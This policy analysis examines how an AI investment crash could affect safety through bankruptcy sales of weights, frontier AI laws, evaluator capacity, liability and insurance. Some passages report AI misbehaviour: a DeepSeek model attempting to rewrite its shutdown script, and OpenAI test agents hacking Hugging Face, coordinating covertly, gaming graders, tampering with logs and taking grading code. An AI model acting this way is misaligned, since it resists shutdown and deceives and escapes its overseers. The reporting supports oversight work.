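In a typical US bankruptcy case, the company keeps operating while it looks for a buyer. It finds a first bidder, invites higher offers and asks the judge to approve the best one. The judge mainly considers whether the sale was conducted fairly and makes business sense for the creditors. A judge can accept a lower bid for a good reason, but there is no rule that a safer owner counts as one.

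The managers of a bankrupt developer would probably need the court's permission to publish a valuable model, because they have to protect its value for creditors. If the developer published the model shortly before bankruptcy, creditors might argue that it had given away property while insolvent, as FTX's lawyers argued about that company's donations. Nobody has tested this argument on model weights, and even if the creditors won, no court could retrieve every copy.

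#### Whether the buyer must keep the safety framework

A failed developer's safety framework probably would not bind a new owner. A court can sell a company's property free of most old claims, and a safety framework is usually a published policy, not a contract with the public. Someone who bought only the weights could ignore the framework, while someone who took over the whole company would inherit it but could rewrite it, as Anthropic has rewritten its own.

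California would still require large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, but this requirement covers only companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that had bought its model might therefore be exempt, though this is untested.

The government or a major creditor could ask the judge to approve the sale only if the buyer accepts safety conditions. A buyer in a hurry might agree, particularly if refusing meant months of argument in court.

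#### Who guards the files

Until the sale, the bankrupt company would have to protect the weights while staff were leaving, on a budget that its lenders and the court had approved. A model the size of K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so a departing employee could carry it away on a portable drive.

Creditors would have good reason to pay for security, because they would lose money if a rival got a free copy of the model. They would have less reason to pay staff to watch for dangerous use while the model was online. Switching it off would reduce this risk, but the company would lose customers and probably get a lower price in a sale.

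#### What happens to users' data

The closest precedent is the March 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 15 million customers. US law restricts the sale of consumers' identifiable data when the sale conflicts with the company's privacy policy. The judge had to decide whether a buyer could acquire the customers' genetic data, and an independent ombudsman examined the privacy risks.

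The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million for 23andMe. A nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, won with $305 million. More than two dozen states had sued to stop a sale without customers' consent. The nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, which about 1.9 million had already asked to do. The judge approved the sale in June, and it closed in July, less than four months after the bankruptcy filing.

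The case suggests that public pressure can win conditions from a buyer, even in a fast sale. But the states could rely on privacy laws, some written specifically for genetic data, and they have no equally strong law to make a buyer test an AI model. The ombudsman's job was also to protect customers, while the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have used it.

Conversations with a chatbot can be as private as genetic data. Whether the ombudsman rule would cover all of them is untested. Users could ask the seller to delete their conversations, but deletion would not remove what a model had already learned from them. Business customers would depend mainly on their contracts.

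AI developers may also buy data from other failed companies. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that in November 2026 a judge approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google.

### What published weights do to safety

When a developer goes bankrupt, its published weights stay in circulation, along with copies stripped of their safeguards. There may be nobody responsible for warning users about faults.

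Attackers were already using open models in 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks to freely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to paid ones. The software lets AI agents search for weaknesses quickly and at scale. Both criminals and state-backed groups have used Artex, the most prominent of these programs.

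This is good evidence that open models help attackers, but it doesn't show that closing them would stop the attacks, because the agency also blamed resold access and did not say how many attacks used each. The agency found no new kinds of weakness and said that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this could change.

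Webster cites a US and UK government analysis that found recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A downloaded copy lacks these filters unless its user adds them.

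Public weights let outsiders run tests of this kind without the developer's permission. DeepSeek published its policy about a week after Concordia AI's results, though the timing does not prove that the results prompted the policy. DeepSeek also argues that companies can run open models on their own computers to find weaknesses before attackers do, and that outside programmers can use the models to build safety tools. These benefits would matter more after a crash, because researchers could keep studying and repairing an open model after its developer shut down, whereas a closed model would disappear if nobody bought it.

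Selective release can give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered Mythos to organisations it trusted, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers found them. This works only while attackers lack a comparable model. Webster puts the leading Chinese open models roughly six months behind the best American ones. If a severe crash stopped the leading American developers from improving their models while others kept publishing theirs, that gap would shrink, and defenders would have less time to fix their systems before attackers could download a similarly capable model.

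## Whether regulators and outside evaluators could keep up

Frontier AI laws mostly apply to companies based on how much compute they have used and how much they earn, and a funding crash would change both. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would stay covered in any likely crash, but a small company that bought a failed developer's model could be exempt from almost every duty. The shortage of testers is probably a bigger problem, because most overseers have small budgets and see only what developers agree to show them.

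### How the laws choose their targets

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward this total, as well as the original training run. Renting enough H100s to reach the threshold would cost about $190 million at the October 2026 price.

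All these developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their tests for catastrophic risks, and report regularly on the risks of models they use internally.

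New York's RAISE Act applies the same two thresholds from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version counted spending instead of revenue and applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's answers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The old test would have worked better in a crash, because a company's past spending would have kept it covered even if its revenue disappeared, which can happen within a year.

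The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also put models trained with less compute in this category based on their abilities or number of users. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

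As of December 2026, no US federal law required developers to test frontier models. An executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary testing programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that officials use a secret threshold for hacking ability and ask developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a model to selected partners. A threshold based on ability would keep working however cheap training became. But a developer that urgently needed income from its next model could refuse to take part, and outsiders cannot judge the tests. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

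### Which developers would drop out

| What happens | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's revenue falls below $500 million | It can drop its safety framework the following year, but must still report on new models and incidents | No change |
| A developer trains its next model with compute below the threshold | The law does not cover the new model | The Commission can still cover it because of its abilities |
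| A large company buys the whole developer | All duties continue | All duties continue |
| A small company buys only the weights | Probably no duties | Possibly the seller's duties, if the buyer offers the model in Europe |

Falling revenue would hardly change the leading developers' duties. Anthropic's sales would have to drop by more than 99% from their pace in the third quarter of 2026 before it escaped the heavier duties. A larger gap in the revenue test is that a start-up funded by investors could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and owe only the lighter duties because it had nothing to sell yet.

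Training methods that need less compute are a greater threat to the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took five times as much compute as California's limit. If the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8 a year, a developer could train an equally good model below that limit after roughly one and a half to four years. Getting below Europe's lower limit would take about four to ten years. Cheaper chips, however, would bring more developers under the law. If chip rents halved after a crash, training a model at California's limit would cost about $95 million, which many more companies could afford.

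California's legislators expected some of this. They wrote in the act that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. A state department must also recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Selling a developer in pieces creates the largest gap. A bankrupt developer might, for example, sell its weights to a small software company and its customer contracts to a cloud provider, while its researchers find jobs elsewhere. California's law applies to whoever did the training, so the software company would probably have no obligations under it, even if it fine-tuned the model. New York's law also leaves out companies that only license or host models developed by others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements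 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original developer would still be covered, but it would no longer have staff or a model.

In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, reaching that threshold would cost about $64 million, while removing the model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars.

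### What the overseers have to work with

| Overseer | Money and staff | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| US federal centre (CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI) | $10 million to $11 million a year | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, most of them not testing models | Legal power to demand documents and access |
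| METR | Donations; dozens of staff | Each developer's consent |
| Apollo Research | Grants and paid work; dozens of staff | Each developer's consent |

The American centre is the weakest of the public bodies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will soften the centre's findings, though others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

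The European office has the strongest legal powers but has had little time to use them. It also needs outside help with technical work, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for testing and related research. The British institute has far more specialists than most governments, but no law requires developers to let it test anything.

Outside evaluators can tell deliberate deception from a mistake much more easily if they can read a model's private reasoning. Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether models deceive their users and developers, had this access in 2025 when it worked with OpenAI on tests of the o3 model. OpenAI hides that reasoning from ordinary users.

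### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate. The three report spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

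In that time they learned that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, had been using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats and tried to tamper with its logs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the finished model, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records.

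But OpenAI defined which dates counted as the incident, and the investigators agreed to cover nothing after 13 July. OpenAI says that six days later, agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. The public has only OpenAI's description of that episode. OpenAI could also remove information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring, but it still depends on what they were allowed to examine.

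The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to keep records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own findings. SB 53 would not guarantee this. It defines a serious incident mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly argue that the attack on Hugging Face met none of these conditions.

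A crash could make developers less willing to cooperate with outside investigators. Hosting them takes up engineers' time, which a shrinking company can hardly spare, and an embarrassing report could scare off its remaining investors. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate air accidents without relying on airlines' goodwill, because it can demand records and decide what to examine, and airlines cannot edit its findings.

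### A few rich survivors or many small builders

If a severe crash left only two or three frontier developers, overseers would know whom to watch and could test each model more thoroughly. The example developer in an earlier section spent $300 million a year testing four models, or $75 million each. If an outside check cost a tenth of that, the British institute's entire budget would pay for about ten checks a year, but three developers with four releases each would need twelve. If the crash instead left forty small builders with two releases each, they would need 80 checks, and the institute could spend only $1 million on each.

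However, the survivors would be harder to punish. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large auditors remained. When American prosecutors had a strong case against one of them, KPMG, in 2005, they settled for $456 million instead of bringing charges that might have destroyed it. A government whose army, hospitals and offices relied on two AI developers would be just as reluctant to shut one down. Evaluators would also have more to lose by offending a developer. If METR offends one now, it can still study several others, but with only two left it would risk losing access to half the frontier developers.

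Small builders have less political influence, and a regulator could close one without much harm to the economy. But regulators would first have to find them. Many would train below the legal thresholds, adapt open weights or work through networks with no single owner. Regulating the companies that rent out chips and host models would be more practical, since there are far fewer of them. This would not help with copies of models already on private computers.

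A severe crash could easily produce both situations at once, with a few companies at the frontier and many builders using cheap chips some distance behind. Most of the testing budget should then go to the frontier companies' models, because dangerous abilities would usually appear there first. Testing those models would also show governments what smaller builders might be able to do a year or two later.

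### Hiring specialists and keeping budgets

Like nonprofits, public testers could do much better work if they hired researchers laid off by developers. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. That salary can't compete with a frontier developer's shares while their price is rising, but it might after a crash.

Governments would still struggle to hire these people quickly. Security checks take months, many researchers are foreign citizens, and Google could make an offer within a week. Conflict-of-interest rules also generally prevent US officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a former OpenAI employee who still held OpenAI shares they couldn't sell might be barred from evaluating OpenAI. The government could waive the rule or have the employee test other companies' models.

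Public bodies also need money to hire staff. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American centre, planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while the request for its laboratories as a whole fell from about $844 million to $729 million. The increase shows that officials consider AI important, but an agency that is losing money elsewhere may not be able to protect that increase for long. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still set its budget every year.

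Earlier downturns suggest that regulators get more money when the public blames their industry for the crisis. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had a budget about two thirds larger in 2003 than in 2001. In 2010, the British government decided to cut funding by 35% for its workplace safety regulator, which had nothing to do with the 2008 crisis. After an AI crash, politicians would probably blame lenders and misleading accounts, so financial regulators would have a better claim to new money than AI testers.

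Charging developers for supervision would avoid some of this. New York's financial regulator recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it oversees, and Davis Polk notes that a new office within it will administer the RAISE Act. Dividing a fixed total among developers would be safer than charging each a percentage of revenue. If an office cost $20 million a year, seven developers would pay about $3 million each, and two remaining developers could easily pay $10 million each. METR and Apollo could not impose such a charge, and a crash could make the donors they rely on poorer.

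### Suing a company that cannot pay

As the earlier example of a $100 million test showed, liability gives a developer less reason to be careful when it could not pay for the harm. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In simplified form, a company chooses how careful to be by minimising

cost of care + chance of an accident × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

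Suppose the $100 million test would only halve the 1% chance of $50 billion in damage. It would still prevent $250 million of expected damage, so society should want the developer to run it. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful, but it can't pay more than it has. If it has less than $50 billion, the test saves it half a percent of its assets on average, so it will pay for the test only if it has more than $20 billion.

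Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it was careless. If running the test counts as being careful, doing so removes the whole 1% risk of losing everything, and $10 billion in assets is enough to make the test worthwhile. Negligence therefore gives poorer companies a stronger reason to take care, but only if courts can say what a careful developer would have done, and AI has few settled standards.

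Pat Akey and Ian Appel found evidence of this problem in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because companies invested less in reducing pollution, not because they produced more. A hyperscaler that bought a failing AI developer could likewise keep it as a separate subsidiary with few assets. California would count the parent's revenue when deciding which safety rules applied, but victims might be able to collect only from the subsidiary.

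#### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI could pay a very large penalty today. But its savings could run out within two years if it had to honour all its computing contracts, and a major lawsuit can easily take longer than that.

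If OpenAI went bankrupt first, California could probably continue the case but would have to wait with other creditors for any money. In a liquidation, punitive penalties are usually paid after ordinary debts, so the state might get nothing. While OpenAI kept operating, a court order requiring better safeguards would be more useful than a fine, but the order might not bind a company that bought only the models.

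The case could also make other developers less willing to let investigators in, because anything they find might help someone sue. Aviation law deals with this by barring the safety board's conclusions about an accident from lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to cooperate, and victims could still use the underlying facts.

#### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause, as most do for drivers. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed this for advanced AI in 2024. In the example above, full insurance would cost at least $500 million without the test and $250 million with it, so even a developer with few assets would save money by running the test. But this works only if the insurer can check that the developer ran the test properly. If the insurer can't check and charges the same price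 either way, insurance removes the developer's remaining reason to be careful.

Insurers are not ready to offer anything like $50 billion of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers work together. Most of the risk now falls under policies that were written for other purposes and don't price it in, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. AI changes too quickly for insurers to rely on past claims, so the paper recommends basing prices partly on how well a system performs in tests. That could give independent evaluators a new source of income, though it would come from insurers with a commercial interest.

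Three developers account for more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. For the worst disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement, in which all of them must contribute after a serious accident, bringing the total available to about $16 billion.

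A mutual would be vulnerable to a funding crash, because its members could all lose money at once and some might shut down. It would be safer to collect the money in advance, while developers can still raise it, and keep it out of AI shares. A government guarantee would survive a crash, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk unless developers paid a fair price for the guarantee.

### Whether a crash would make new laws easier

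Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who wants to restrict AI development, argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would be the best time to push for restrictions. Executives would be distracted and have less money for lobbying, journalists would be more critical, and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen would rather campaign then than wait for an AI disaster, which might come too late and might not change policy.

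Benjamin Todd expects the opposite. If AI companies appeared to be failing, legislators would feel less urgency, and people who had warned about powerful AI would look as though they had believed the industry's advertising. Todd does not think this reaction would be rational, since a 50% fall in AI shares would delay Todd's own forecasts by only a couple of years. Leicht also worries that those people would lose credibility, and expects populist campaigns against AI to benefit instead. Leicht advises researchers whose forecasts look wrong to keep quiet for a while, because pointing to the caveats in old predictions would make matters worse.

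They disagree less than it seems, because Ellen also expects the public to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. She therefore wants a broader coalition of artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, religious groups and families harmed by deepfakes. Such a coalition might win rules on copyright or data centres, but these would do little to stop somebody using a model to make a weapon. A reader of Ellen's essay also objected that companies probably would not all fail together and that people would keep using AI. That fits the evidence on who could survive a crash, since Google would still have plenty of money for lobbying.

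The best-known law to follow a technology bust is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives certify their companies' accounts and created a new body to inspect auditors. It partly supports Ellen, because it passed the Senate 99 to 0 despite businesses' complaints about the cost. But by then technology shares had been falling for more than two years. Congress finally acted because of fraud, first at the energy company Enron and then at the telecoms company WorldCom, which admitted to false accounts five weeks before the president signed the act.

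The act also did nothing about the internet. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on online privacy. In October 2001 its new chairman said no such law was needed yet. This looks like the loss of urgency that Todd predicts, though the change of president and the September 11 attacks probably mattered more than the crash.

British railways followed a similar pattern. A financial panic in 1866 led to an 1868 law that standardised railway companies' accounts. Parliament did not require better brakes and signals on all passenger lines until 1889, less than three months after about 80 people died in a crash near Armagh. In both countries, financial losses led to rules that protected investors, but it took an accident to get safety rules for passengers.

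Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may therefore help AI safety campaigners more than a crash would. Momentum for regulation was already building in 2026, while money was still plentiful. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state laws, which could leave more of the oversight to a federal government with hardly any testers.

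Politics could help cause a crash. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) attributes the fall partly to the prospect of new rules. Legislators might hesitate to pass the bill if share prices fell again, especially if voters' pensions were losing money. But if a crash exposed fraud at an AI company, Congress would probably act quickly. The Senate already had an accounting bill when WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts, and safety rules would have the best chance of passing if their supporters also had a finished bill ready.
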